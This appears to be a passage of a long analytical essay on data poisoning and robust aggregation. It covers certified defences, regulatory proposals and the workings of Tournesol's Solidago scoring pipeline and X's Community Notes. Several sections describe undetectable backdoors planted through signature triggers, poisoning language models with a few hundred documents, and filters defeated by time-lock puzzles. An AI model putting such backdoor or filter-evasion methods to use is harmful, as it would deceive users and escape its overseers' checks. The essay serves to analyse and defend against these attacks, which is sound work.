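Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "highly robust". That seems generous for the last column, where one malicious phone in 10,000 lowered the accuracy of two of the models by about 10 points. Their results with simple defences are more convincing. When the server used an established defence, such as capping the length of each phone's update, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings even when 1% of phones were malicious. Limiting how much data each phone could contribute also worked well against false data.

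The estimate of what attackers can afford is open to dispute. At the researchers' suggested price of $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers and ways to avoid detection, and the researchers point out that a criminal with that many compromised phones could make more money from fraud. A government that wanted to influence what a billion people read might still consider the attack cheap.

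More importantly, the researchers assume that the company has already blocked fake accounts and consider only attackers who want to lower a model's overall accuracy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry most about fake accounts that promote a particular message, and the experiments on language models show that changing a model's behaviour in one narrow way takes far less poisoned data than damaging it generally. Web text also lacks the protection of a phone's security software. The study therefore provides little evidence about scraped text, although it is good evidence about keyboards.

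### Defences that come with a certificate

A certified defence guarantees that a particular answer will stay the same as long as the number of malicious contributors is below a stated limit. Voting is one simple way to get this guarantee. Suppose a developer divides contributors into 100 groups, trains a separate model on each group's data and lets the models vote on every answer. A malicious contributor can spoil only one model. If the vote is 70 to 30, 19 malicious contributors cannot change the result, because even if each flipped one vote, the count would still be 51 to 49.

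The guarantee is much weaker when honest people disagree. If the vote is 52 to 48, the guarantee covers only one malicious contributor, because two could produce a tie. This fits the EPFL argument closely, since the defence is strong on questions where people's data agree but weak on questions like the one about the greatest tennis player.

It would also require a language model developer to train at least 501 models to withstand 250 poisoned documents in 250 different groups, even if all the models would otherwise agree. Splitting Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens among them would leave each with about 30 billion. A fact that appears in only one group's data would be outvoted, so the combined system would lose the rare items that an accurate model must remember, according to Feldman's theory.

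Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of several defences on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 participants who held different kinds of data. Plain averaging reached 86.6%, as did averaging with a cap on the length of each participant's update, which had no established guarantee. Two certified methods reached 74.2% and 64.1%. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues designed for participants with similar data, reached 46.9%. The experiment used small image models and older defences, but the results fit the claim that strong guarantees reduce accuracy when people's data differ.

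Differential privacy gives another kind of certificate, since it limits how much one person's data can change a model, even if that data is deliberately false. In current language models, the limit is far too weak to protect against poisoning. The 250 poisoned documents would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences, and simply adding the ε of 2 for each sequence gives a total of 820. The guarantee would therefore allow the poison to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e⁸²⁰.

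### Two impossibility results that don't involve disagreement

Cryptographers have reached pessimistic conclusions about AI security by a different route. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody else can detect. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a known formula. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. A tester without the key would need an impossible number of attempts to find such an input.

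The attacker here is whoever trains the model. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* gives the example of a company that builds a system for a client and sells the key to the highest bidder. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to worry about content moderation, where a platform's insiders could let an ally's posts through. They suggest several parties train such models together, in a way others can verify.

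The second result concerns filters, which have to use less computation than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, provided that time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe. These puzzles are messages that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation, so a powerful model can open a harmful request locked in one, while a much faster filter can't.

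Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents this as a limit on every filter of this type. The theorem shows only that vulnerable models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. In 2016 a thief stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

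The theorem also applies only to filters that have no access to the model's internal workings. Anthropic's newer system falls partly outside it, because its probe reads the model's computations. This suggests that developers should examine those computations as well as the model's text, though it doesn't prove the system secure.

Neither cryptographic result depends on differences between users. A dishonest company could hide a backdoor in a model trained on a single careful author's work, and a slow puzzle would defeat a fast filter even if all writers agreed. Vetting the people who supply data therefore wouldn't remove either problem. Theorem 2 does depend on differences between users, because its lower bound disappears when honest people submit the same vector. The cryptographic results support the premise that repairs carry no guarantee, but they don't support the claim that heterogeneity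 is what makes large models unsafe.

### What would a model have to show?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want regulators to presume that large models break the law, for example on data protection or discrimination, until an independent and well-funded agency certifies them. The presumption would apply even without evidence of a violation, because companies' secrecy makes such evidence hard to obtain. The proposed moratorium covers any high-dimensional model that learns mostly from varied users' data, so it would extend beyond chatbots to YouTube's recommendations and much online advertising.

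The researchers do not say what standard a model must meet to be certified. If the agency required a security guarantee, their argument implies that no highly accurate large model could pass, so certification would amount to a permanent ban on such models. If it accepted good test results instead, it would be relying on the method they reject. In one footnote they call for legal limits on ε "much smaller than 1", which suggests they would prefer the strict standard. VaultGemma, with ε of up to 2 for a single sequence, would not meet such a limit.

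The researchers might accept this consequence and tell companies to sell smaller or less accurate models. That position is coherent, but the models would be considerably less useful, and the paper does not estimate how much people would lose.

The comparison with aircraft and medicines supports a milder rule. Makers of both must show evidence of safety before selling them, which is a good precedent for putting the burden of proof on AI developers. But drug companies test a medicine on a sample of patients rather than proving that it cannot hurt anyone, and regulators approve many drugs with known side effects because the benefits are larger. By that standard, a model without a mathematical guarantee of safety could still be fit for sale.

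A defender of the EPFL position can reasonably reply that an attacker searches for a model's weaknesses, which a patient's body does not do to a drug. A trial on 3,000 patients helps predict how the next patient will respond, but 3,000 harmless prompts reveal little about a trigger that someone has chosen to be hard to find. The theorem on undetectable backdoors implies that an agency can't rule out a backdoor just by querying the finished model, so it would also have to inspect the training data and the training process.

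Most software has no proof of security either, and people sensibly use browsers and operating systems anyway. Their makers find flaws and release fixes. A poisoned model is harder to fix, because the developer may not be able to tell which documents caused the problem, and removing their influence may require costly retraining. One model may also serve hundreds of millions of people, who would all receive the same planted falsehood. These differences justify more caution with large AI models than with ordinary software, but they don't show that nobody should use the models.

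### Does safety belong to the model or to its use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that asking whether a model is safe usually makes no sense without saying where it will be used. Their main example is phishing. A fraudulent email may look just like an ordinary one, because the harm lies in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

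Their essay is about misuse, and they write that the argument applies less strongly to other failures. The argument works fairly well for poisoning. A false drug dose matters much more in a hospital than in a game, and a programmer can test poisoned code before running it. An agency could therefore require strong evidence for medical advice or content moderation and much less for a tool whose output somebody checks. That would be more practical than a single certificate covering every use of a model.

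The argument is weaker for privacy. Narayanan and Kapoor list memorised copyrighted text as an exception, because its appearance in an answer is a problem whatever the reader does with it. The same is true of a stranger's medical history. The harm also depends somewhat on context, since a model that reveals an address does less additional harm if any search engine would reveal it too. Narayanan and Kapoor call this additional harm the marginal risk, and it is a better measure of harm than whether a leak is possible.

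### Pausing for other reasons

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the strongest case for continuing AI development, from which he profits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He points to benefits for medicine, science and the poor, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and argues that careful developers can make the risks very small, though never zero. Unless a moratorium applies to everyone, a cautious company may also lose its customers to a careless one.

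Amodei nevertheless wants to slow down. His essay proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limiting how fast AI improves itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has put off training its next model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is too little and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

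Their disagreement is mostly about whether people can keep control of superintelligent AI, and has little to do with poisoned data. A pause to prevent loss of control would apply to the development of the most powerful models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' revised demand applies to deployment, and would cover a recommendation system that nobody expects to become superintelligent.

Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would help with both problems, because they could examine how a company gathers and filters its data. They could not learn this by questioning the finished model. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

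Hoang later suggested a size limit for models in highly adversarial settings. This is more specific than a moratorium, and a regulator could enforce it more easily than a general presumption of illegality, but the argument for the threshold is too informal to be a good basis for a law.

### What regulators have required

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly meets these demands. It requires summaries of training data, and its Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk and for the equipment they run on. This protects a model more from theft and intrusion than from false text on the open web.

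Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. It mentions data poisoning by name and requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data, but it does not require proof that these measures will work. Many providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance before sale, and general-purpose models need no certificate from an independent agency.

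California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It sets no standard for where training data comes from or how well models resist poisoning, so a developer can comply without showing that 250 planted documents would not change its model's behaviour.

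## How Tournesol turns comparisons of videos into scores

El-Mhamdi and colleagues say a secure database of human judgments is missing, and laws on training data do not supply one. They want such a database because they object to the usual aim of machine learning, which is to fit whatever people have already written or clicked on. They call this aim a disputable political position that treats the status quo as normal.

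Even without fake accounts, a model trained this way would repeat real people's propaganda and neglect important subjects that few people write about, which the researchers call "mute news". Some of this neglect is deliberate. According to research they cite, most Chinese disinformation seems to aim at distracting the public from controversial topics, and the sugar industry promoted studies on the dangers of fat to divert attention from sugar. A fact-checker would miss both tactics, because the distracting material may be true. To correct the imbalance, a developer has to know what people think deserves attention, which their posts and clicks don't reliably show.

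### The platform

Tournesol, French for "sunflower", is a website that collects such judgments about YouTube videos. A Swiss association of the same name runs it. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) introduced the site in a paper also called *Tournesol*. They already argued that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, and they hoped that a large set of reliable judgments would become the foundation for safer recommendation systems, content moderation and chatbots. Three of the sixteen authors, Hoang, El-Mhamdi and Rouault, later worked on the paper about large AI models.

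A contributor chooses two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think should be recommended more widely. In the 2021 design, the slider ran from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right video is far better). The site showed only this overall comparison by default, but contributors could also compare the videos on nine other criteria. These included reliability, importance, clarity, encouragement of better habits, and a low risk that viewers would misunderstand the content. Contributors could skip any criterion or state how confident they were. The site combines the answers into a score for each video and bases its recommendations on the scores.

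Hoang and colleagues chose comparisons over star ratings because people use rating scales differently. A mathematics video rated by rigorous reviewers may get a lower mark for reliability than a worse video rated by more lenient ones. Comparisons reduce this problem but don't remove it, because two people who prefer the same video may still move the slider by different amounts.

For each video, contributors decide whether to make their judgments public. Anyone may download the public comparisons and reuse them under a Creative Commons licence. Private judgments stay on the server but still affect the scores, so people can rate videos on subjects that would be dangerous for them to discuss openly. The site also recorded response times and slider movements, which might help researchers recognise careful answers.

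Since September 2023, Tournesol has computed its scores with Solidago, a system of six modules that run one after another. Beylerian, Colbois and colleagues (2022) described an earlier, four-step version in which contributors judge what they would recommend widely if they were the recommendation algorithm. The default settings below come from Solidago's documentation, mainly Tournesol's *Pipeline*.

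For example, contributors Alice and Bob might both compare a lecture on vaccines with a prank video, while a third contributor, Carol, compares the lecture with a film about bridges.

### Trust and voting rights

The first module gives each account a trust score between 0 and 1. Tournesol keeps a list of email domains where an attacker would probably struggle to create many accounts, such as those of EPFL and the World Health Organization. Alice has an EPFL address, so she starts at 0.8. Gmail is not on the list, because anyone can open several Gmail accounts. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this test excludes most potential contributors and may still let some fake accounts through.

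Contributors can therefore vouch for one another. Tournesol's *Trust propagation* describes the method, LipschiTrust, as a more robust variant of PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links that point to them. Each account passes on 80% of its trust, divided among the people it vouches for and an imaginary recipient that counts as five people. If Alice has 0.64 to pass on and vouches only for Bob, he gets a sixth of it, or about 0.11. If she then vouches for somebody else, Bob's share falls only to about 0.09. Without the imaginary recipient, it would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, and contributors might hesitate to vouch for a second person.

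If Alice carelessly vouches for a thousand fake accounts, together they receive slightly less than 0.64. They can vouch for one another, but at most 80% of the trust survives each time they pass it on, so their total can never exceed 0.64/(1 − 0.8), or 3.2, which is as much as four people with trusted email addresses have. The method does not protect against an attacker who takes over a trusted domain and creates thousands of addresses there. Hoang and colleagues exclude personal domains because of this danger, since their owners could be hacked.

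The second module converts trust into voting rights, which are the weights that contributors' judgments carry for a particular video. For public judgments, nobody's voting right is lower than their trust score, and the module raises the least trusted contributors to a common minimum. It sets this minimum so that the extra weight, over and above people's trust, comes to no more than

2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the people who rated the video)

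with a maximum of 1 per person. Suppose that all three contributors judge the lecture publicly. Alice has a trust score of 0.8, Bob has 0.11 and Carol, for whom nobody has vouched, has 0. The module can hand out about 2.09 in extra weight, which is just about enough to give all three a full voting right of 1.

The rule is much stricter when many unknown accounts rate the same video. If 50 people with a trust score of 0.8 and 100 unknown accounts rate a video, the unknown accounts share an extra weight of 6, or 0.06 each, against the trusted contributors' 40. If only unknown accounts have rated a video, their combined weight is at most 2, however many there are. A private judgment counts half as much as a public one.

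### Learning one person's scores

The third module turns each contributor's comparisons into scores for the videos they have compared. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that every item has a hidden score, s. The probability that somebody prefers item a to item b is then

1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))

This is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if a's score is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

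A slider provides more information than a win or loss. Its position, r, runs from −1 for the left video to +1 for the right one, and t is the right video's score minus the left video's. In the generalised model that Tournesol uses, the probability of a position is proportional to e^(rt). If the two scores are equal, every position is equally likely. If they differ by 5, the average position is 0.8 of the way from the centre to the higher-scoring video's end.

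The module chooses the scores that make the contributor's answers most probable, while assuming that very large scores are unlikely. It does this by minimising

(sum over videos of s² / (2 × 7²)) + (sum over comparisons of ln(sinh(t)/t) − r × t)

The first sum pulls every score gently towards zero. The 7 in it is the default that Tournesol's *Preference learning* gives for the expected spread of the scores. The second sum measures how badly the scores fit the slider positions.

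Alice sets the slider to 90 in favour of the lecture, which makes r equal to 0.8. The formula gives the lecture a score of about 2 and the prank video about −2. Bob also favours the lecture but sets the slider to only 78, so his scores are about 1 and −1. Carol sets it to 78 in favour of the film about bridges.

| | Prank video | Lecture on vaccines | Film about bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −2 | 2 | |
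| Bob | −1 | 1 | |
| Carol | | −1 | 1 |

*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* proves that the function to minimise is strictly convex, so there is only one best set of scores. These models are also monotone, which means that a video's score cannot fall when a contributor moves the slider towards it. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) point out that many widely used systems that learn from comparisons, including large language models, lack this guarantee. They aim to preserve monotonicity in models that can also generalise to items nobody has compared, which would help Tournesol because it covers only a tiny part of YouTube.

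### Putting different people's scores on one scale

Carol's score for the lecture is −1 because she compared it only with a film that she considers even better, and the model centres each person's scores on zero. A simple average would treat her −1 as a bad review, even though it doesn't mean that she dislikes the lecture.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies votes of this kind, in which each person scores only a small fraction of the items. Stretching everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem, because the lecture then gets 1 from Alice and Bob and 0 from Carol, even if all three agree that the film is best and the prank video worst. The paper proves that any reasonable method fails in this way if it adjusts each person's scores without using anyone else's.

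Attackers can exploit gaps in the data. If no honest person has scored a video, one fake account is enough to determine its mean or median score. Attackers can also score the same videos as honest people, but in a way that distorts the comparison between scales. Measuring everyone against a few reference videos would not solve the problem, because slightly changing the set of reference videos could cause a sudden jump in the results.

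Allouah and colleagues propose a method called Mehestan. It first rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, then corrects them by comparing people with one another. If two videos are 0.5 apart on Bob's scale and 1 apart on Alice's, the comparison gives a multiplier of 2 for Bob's scores. Mehestan calculates a multiplier for Bob from each person who has scored at least two of the same videos, then averages them, including a multiplier of 1 for Bob himself.

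It then shifts people's scores up or down in the same way. In the example, the lecture is at 1 for Alice, 1 for Bob and 0 for Carol. Comparing Carol with Alice and with Bob gives a shift of +1 each time, and comparing her with herself gives 0, so her scores all move up by the average, 2/3. Alice and Bob each get one shift of −1 and two of 0, so their scores move down by 1/3. All three now have the lecture at 2/3, the prank video at −1/3 and the film at 5/3.

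An attacker could submit absurd suggestions, so Mehestan clips any that lie too far from a central value before averaging them. The permitted distance grows with the number of people, so when enough take part, clipping no longer affects honest suggestions. The method needs no advance estimate of how extreme those suggestions might be. If each person's influence is limited to L = 0.1 and all suggestions lie between −1 and 1, 80 people are enough. With only three people, clipping would block nearly all of the correction in the example, so the rest of the example assumes that many others have rated the same videos.

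Tournesol uses an adapted version in which at most 100 sufficiently active contributors set the common scale. It also shifts the scores so that about 15% fall below zero, and rescales them so that about 90% lie within 1 of the middle. A video that hardly anybody has rated starts at zero, so it ranks below most of the rated videos until it gathers support.

### Combining the scores

The fifth module combines everybody's scores for a video. In the version that Allouah and colleagues analyse, the result is the value of m that minimises

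m² / (2L) + w₁ × |m − s₁| + w₂ × |m − s₂| + … + w_N × |m − s_N|

Here s₁ is the first person's score for the video, w₁ is that person's voting right, and so on for all N people who scored it. Without the first term, the answer would be an ordinary median weighted by voting rights. The first term pulls the answer towards zero, so the method is called a quadratically regularised median.

Each person pulls m towards their own score with a force equal to their voting right, no matter how far away the score is. The first term pulls m back towards zero with a force of m/L. Unless m comes to rest exactly on somebody's score, the forces balance at

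m = L × (total weight of people with higher scores − total weight of people with lower scores)

Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol each score the lecture at 1 after the adjustments of scale. With L = 0.1 and a voting right of 1 for everyone, its combined score is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. If two more people also score it at 1, the combined score rises to 0.5. If a fake account then scores it at −10, the combined score falls to 0.1 × (5 − 1), or 0.4, and a score of minus a million would have the same effect.

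| Scores for the video | Mean | Median | Regularised median, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Five people at 1, one fake account at −10 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Two people at 1, three fake accounts at −10 | −5.6 | −10 | −0.1 |
| One fake account at −10 | −10 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Twenty people at 1, one fake account at −10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In general, a new person with a voting right of w adds a force of at most w. The pull towards zero grows enough to balance that force once m has moved by L × w, so nobody can move the result by more than L times their voting right. Allouah and colleagues call this property Lipschitz resilience. It holds even when fake accounts are in the majority on a video, whereas the ordinary median gives no protection then.

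The protection depends on the first two modules. A hundred fake accounts with full voting rights could move a score by as much as 10, when most scores are within 1 of the middle of the scale. But if only unknown accounts have rated the video, their combined voting right is at most 2, so they can move its score by at most 0.2.

Limiting each contributor's influence also makes exaggeration less useful. Hoang and colleagues described the principle behind Tournesol's first algorithm as "one contributor, one unit force" and considered it somewhat strategyproof, meaning that people usually gain little by misreporting their preferences. The full system is harder to analyse because a contributor's scores also affect how the system adjusts other people's scales. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether Mehestan is strategyproof.

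This protection makes scores less accurate when a video has few contributors. If five people all give a video a 1, the system reports 0.5, and it takes ten people with full voting rights to bring the result up to 1. A video that eight people score at 0.7 gets 0.7, so it ranks above one that five people score at 1. This is awkward for a project that wants to promote neglected subjects, since videos about them probably attract few contributors. A larger L would reduce the problem but would give each fake account more influence.

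By default, Solidago uses the 20th percentile instead of the median used in this example. Once many people have rated a video, its score is roughly the level that 80% of the voting weight meets or exceeds. Each person's influence is still limited, but contributors who rate the video below its current score pull four times as hard as those who rate it above. This setting favours videos that nearly everyone approves of, and it lets a determined minority of somewhat more than a fifth keep a popular video's score low.

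The sixth module converts the result into a number between −100 and 100 for display:

displayed score = 100 × m / √(1 + m²)

The lecture's 0.3 becomes 29, and a result of 1 would become 71. The conversion keeps the videos in the same order but compresses extreme values, so 3 becomes 95 and 10 becomes 99.5.

### What the theory guarantees

A rule that gave every video a score of zero would be impossible to manipulate, so Allouah and colleagues also require their method to learn something about voters' preferences. They prove that Mehestan can recover preferences that all voters share, even if each person scores only some of the items and uses their own scale. For this, any two voters must have scored at least two of the same items, and each voter must have given those two items different scores. Carol doesn't meet this condition because the lecture is the only video that she has scored in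 common with Alice and Bob.

Each item also needs more than N₀ voters, where

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap between two items / smallest gap between two items)²

The gaps are differences in the shared underlying scores, and items with equal scores don't count towards the smallest gap. In an example from the paper, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with L = 0.1 every item needs more than 1,280 voters. For 101 videos spaced evenly from best to worst, the number rises to 800,000 per video. Halving L makes the system twice as resistant to each attacker but doubles the number of voters needed.

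No small website could meet this requirement, but it is a sufficient condition and may be far stricter than necessary. In simulations with only 150 voters, Mehestan recovered shared preferences well when people scored enough of the items. Allouah and colleagues do not know whether the trade-off between resilience and participation is unavoidable or a weakness of their method.

The limit on influence also makes differential privacy possible, with random noise proportional to L. On a site with few contributors, that noise could easily be as large as the differences between videos.

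This is consistent with Theorem 2 of the EPFL paper, which is about how close the result is to the honest average, while Lipschitz resilience limits how much the result changes when somebody joins or leaves. In the example with five honest people, the result was 0.5 away from their unanimous view even without attackers. Tournesol accepts this error in return for a guarantee that holds whatever attackers submit.

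The guarantee of correct results also applies only when voters are unanimous, while the EPFL argument is about people who disagree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that the guarantee can't be extended to majorities. They expect that no method can limit each person's influence and also recover any preference shared by a majority of sufficiently active voters.

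## Does Tournesol withstand fake accounts and disagreement?

Tournesol limits each person's influence no matter what they submit, but its scores are informative only if enough honest people rate the same videos. Hoang and colleagues reported in their 2024 paper on Solidago that the site had over 10,000 users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video had appeared in about 11 comparisons, and the average user had made about 19.

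The numbers behind these averages vary widely. The 2021 *Tournesol* paper found that a few contributors had provided most of the ratings. On *Tournesol (English)*, a community page on the forum network Lemmy, an active user reported comparing about 200 videos since January 2023, around half of which nobody else had compared. The same page lists a video that ranked 209th on Tournesol with 136 comparisons by 47 contributors, so even a high ranking may depend on a few dozen people.

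More recent figures suggest that use is steady but small. The Firefox version of Tournesol's browser extension had 1,676 users in August 2025, and its listing showed 1,916 that October and 1,707 in May 2026. These counts exclude the Chrome version and anyone who uses the website without an extension. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, recorded changes to the platform's code up to March 2025.

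### What fake accounts could do

The Solidago paper used simulated communities to test how closely the recovered scores match the true ones as trustworthy users become rarer. Nobody knows the true scores on Tournesol itself, so the best available check is to work out from the published rules what an attack would do.

The video with 47 contributors had a displayed score of 37, or about 0.4 before the final conversion. Suppose that all 47 have a trust score of 0.8 and rated the video publicly, and that their scores for it are spread evenly over a range of 2. An attacker then gives the video a very low score from each of several hundred Gmail accounts. The rule on voting rights limits the combined weight of these accounts to 2 + 0.1 × (47 × 0.8), or about 5.8, however many there are. With the regularised median and L = 0.1, the score falls to about 0.28, which the site would display as 27. The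 default setting, the 20th percentile, would make the drop larger because it gives low scores more influence.

Videos with few contributors are easier to manipulate. Under the same median rule, one honest person with a full voting right can raise an otherwise unrated video to a displayed score of at most 10, while a crowd of unknown accounts can raise it to 20. Neither score brings the video near 209th place, but on a neglected subject the fake accounts have twice as much influence as a lone enthusiast.

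An attacker would gain much more influence with trusted email addresses. Twenty accounts at one trusted domain would have over 40% as much weight as the 47 contributors together. The 2021 *Tournesol* paper acknowledges that there is no reliable and scalable way to prove that each account belongs to a different person. Tournesol's vouching system asks contributors to confirm that an account's owner is human and has no other account on the site. A friend can easily confirm that the owner is human, but can hardly know whether they have another account.

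### Real people who are not typical

Email checks and vouching do not protect against real people who coordinate. If a popular YouTuber asks 500 fans to favour one video, each fan is a separate person with a legitimate account, so they all count as honest in the theory. Trust scores would reduce the influence of fans who have neither a trusted email address nor someone to vouch for them, but would do the same to any other newcomer who lacks both.

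Even without coordination, Tournesol's contributors may differ from the public. Hoang and colleagues expected in 2021 that young, technologically skilled men would be overrepresented. They asked contributors for demographic information and considered giving stronger voting rights to people from underrepresented groups.

That remedy conflicts with the defence against fake accounts. If women made up 20% of contributors, each woman would need four times a man's voting right for the two groups to have equal weight. Anyone who falsely claimed to be a woman would then quadruple their influence. The site would have to verify personal details, which would discourage the people who most need privacy. The founders also considered giving experts more weight on technical subjects such as vaccines, but people could then gain influence with a false diploma.

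The choice of videos is also skewed. According to the 2021 paper, contributors mostly rated videos they considered particularly worth recommending. Their comparisons can help rank good videos, but are much less useful for identifying videos a platform should stop promoting.

### Does the founders' own argument apply?

The founders' warning about algorithms trained on uncontrolled data could apply to Tournesol itself. Its data come from internet users who disagree with each other, and most have rated only a tiny part of the collection. The project partly controls who these users are, and its algorithm differs from a large AI model in three ways that matter for the theorems.

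| Difference | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A separate score for each video | A false score for one video has little effect on others | Theorem 2 applies even to a single score |
| A limit on each person's weight | One account cannot set a result alone | Honest minorities can still look like attackers |
| Acceptance of less accurate scores | Strong limits on influence become possible | Videos with few contributors stay near zero |

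The first difference is smaller than it looks. With ten criteria and 35,000 videos, Tournesol could have 350,000 scores to learn from about 10,000 users. It would then fail the EPFL paper's own condition for privacy, that there should be far fewer parameters than people. That condition is too strict, because the privacy theorem depends on the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 600 here. But this calculation assumes that every user contributes to every score, and the video above had only 47 contributors.

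Tournesol has an advantage over a neural network because its scores are mostly separate. In the linear models that Hoang studied, honest gradients pointed in many unrelated directions, and an attacker could exploit the extra dimensions. On Tournesol, a contributor who judges one video mainly affects that video's score, with small effects on the scales of other people's scores. Adding videos therefore doesn't make it much easier to attack any one of them, though it does spread honest contributors more thinly.

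Theorem 2 still applies in full to Tournesol. If all 47 contributors had equal weight and 5 were malicious, no method could guarantee an error below 5/42, or about 12%, of the largest score a person may give. The EPFL argument about disagreement applies to Tournesol even though the argument about enormous models does not.

This is consistent with El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument, since they never claimed that a secure system with modest accuracy was impossible. But it counts against some of the project's own language. The 2021 paper called Tournesol's database "secured" while acknowledging that fake accounts could get in. The title of the 2022 *Tournesol* paper included "Security Guarantees", whereas the 2024 title describes only "a modular collaborative scoring pipeline". The later title is more accurate, because no theorem guarantees that the trusted accounts belong to trustworthy people.

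### Are considered judgments better than clicks?

VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* reported that Hoang wanted Tournesol to be a safer, more "benevolent" alternative to YouTube's recommendations. As an example of a bad recommendation, it cited a case documented by Mozilla in which YouTube recommended a video about gun rights to a viewer who had watched one about software rights.

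The founders' case for Tournesol depends on distinguishing preferences from "volitions", meaning what people would prefer to prefer. Someone may click on prank videos every evening and still wish they watched more lectures. Comparing two videos takes more effort than clicking, which may encourage people to think about what they would recommend to others. But the 2021 paper predicted that many contributors would not consider all the consequences of promoting a video, and it left the problem of identifying the more careful judgments to future research.

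No independent study seems to have compared Tournesol's recommendations with YouTube's. In *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators* (2026), Hoang describes an experiment that suggests how researchers could do so. Users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds, showing some users the most hostile political posts first and others calmer ones. After a week, users' hostility towards the other political side had changed by an amount the researchers considered comparable to three years of change in the United States.

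Tournesol's extension already places its recommendations on YouTube's home page. Researchers could randomly assign people to see either Tournesol's recommendations or YouTube's, and ask them weeks later what they had learned and which videos they were glad to have watched. Ratings by Tournesol's contributors alone could not settle which recommendations are better, because the contributors would be judging a list they had chosen.

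Hoang's column focuses far more on recommendation systems than on chatbots. He reports that in February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaks EU law. He argues that investing in alternatives that meet democratic standards could be wiser than sanctions, and names Tournesol, which he directs, as one such alternative. He also points out that the market for targeted advertising on social media is about ten times as large as the chatbot market, which gives companies a strong incentive to capture people's attention.

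Some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He writes that a 2014 experiment on Facebook, which hid some emotional posts, reduced users' activity by about five standard deviations. The original study reported that people wrote at most about 3% fewer words, so the five probably measures statistical certainty, not the size of the effect. The experiment on X better supports his claim that the order of posts matters.

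### Community Notes and agreement across camps

Community Notes, on X, is a much larger system for combining judgments from people who disagree. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate how helpful the notes are. It has hundreds of thousands of contributors, and X publishes both its code and its data. The core of the method predicts each rating as

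average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Nobody tells the system what the viewpoints are. It estimates them, along with the other terms, from the pattern of ratings.

Suppose the average rating is 0.5, raters are equally generous, and they form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If both camps give a note a 1, its helpfulness is 0.5. If one camp gives it a 1 and the other a 0, the best fit gives the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0. Averaging the ratings would give this divisive note 0.5, the same as a mediocre one. X generally shows a note once its helpfulness reaches about 0.4. The real method also pulls all the terms towards zero, so a note needs more support than this example suggests.

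Tournesol's 20th percentile also favours videos with broad approval, but it doesn't identify camps. If 90% of the contributors belong to one camp, the 20th percentile falls within that camp, and a video that the other 10% detest can still get a high score. Community Notes could attribute the same pattern of ratings to viewpoint. This would help a site whose contributors are not typical of the public, if enough people from the smaller camp take part for the system to detect it.

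Theorem 2 doesn't directly limit Community Notes, because the method selects notes based on agreement between camps rather than estimating the average honest opinion. But requiring this agreement means X shows only a small minority of the notes that people write. A correct note on a divisive subject may never appear because one side refuses to rate it helpful.

The method can also be manipulated. In *Community Notes are vulnerable to rater bias and manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters and found that a minority of 5–20% bad raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice. Suppressing a note is easier than promoting a false one, because attackers only have to create the appearance of disagreement. To promote a false note, they would need approval from both camps, perhaps by building up accounts that had rated like ordinary members of each.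 X requires a verified phone number, which makes such accounts more expensive but doesn't stop people who own several phones.

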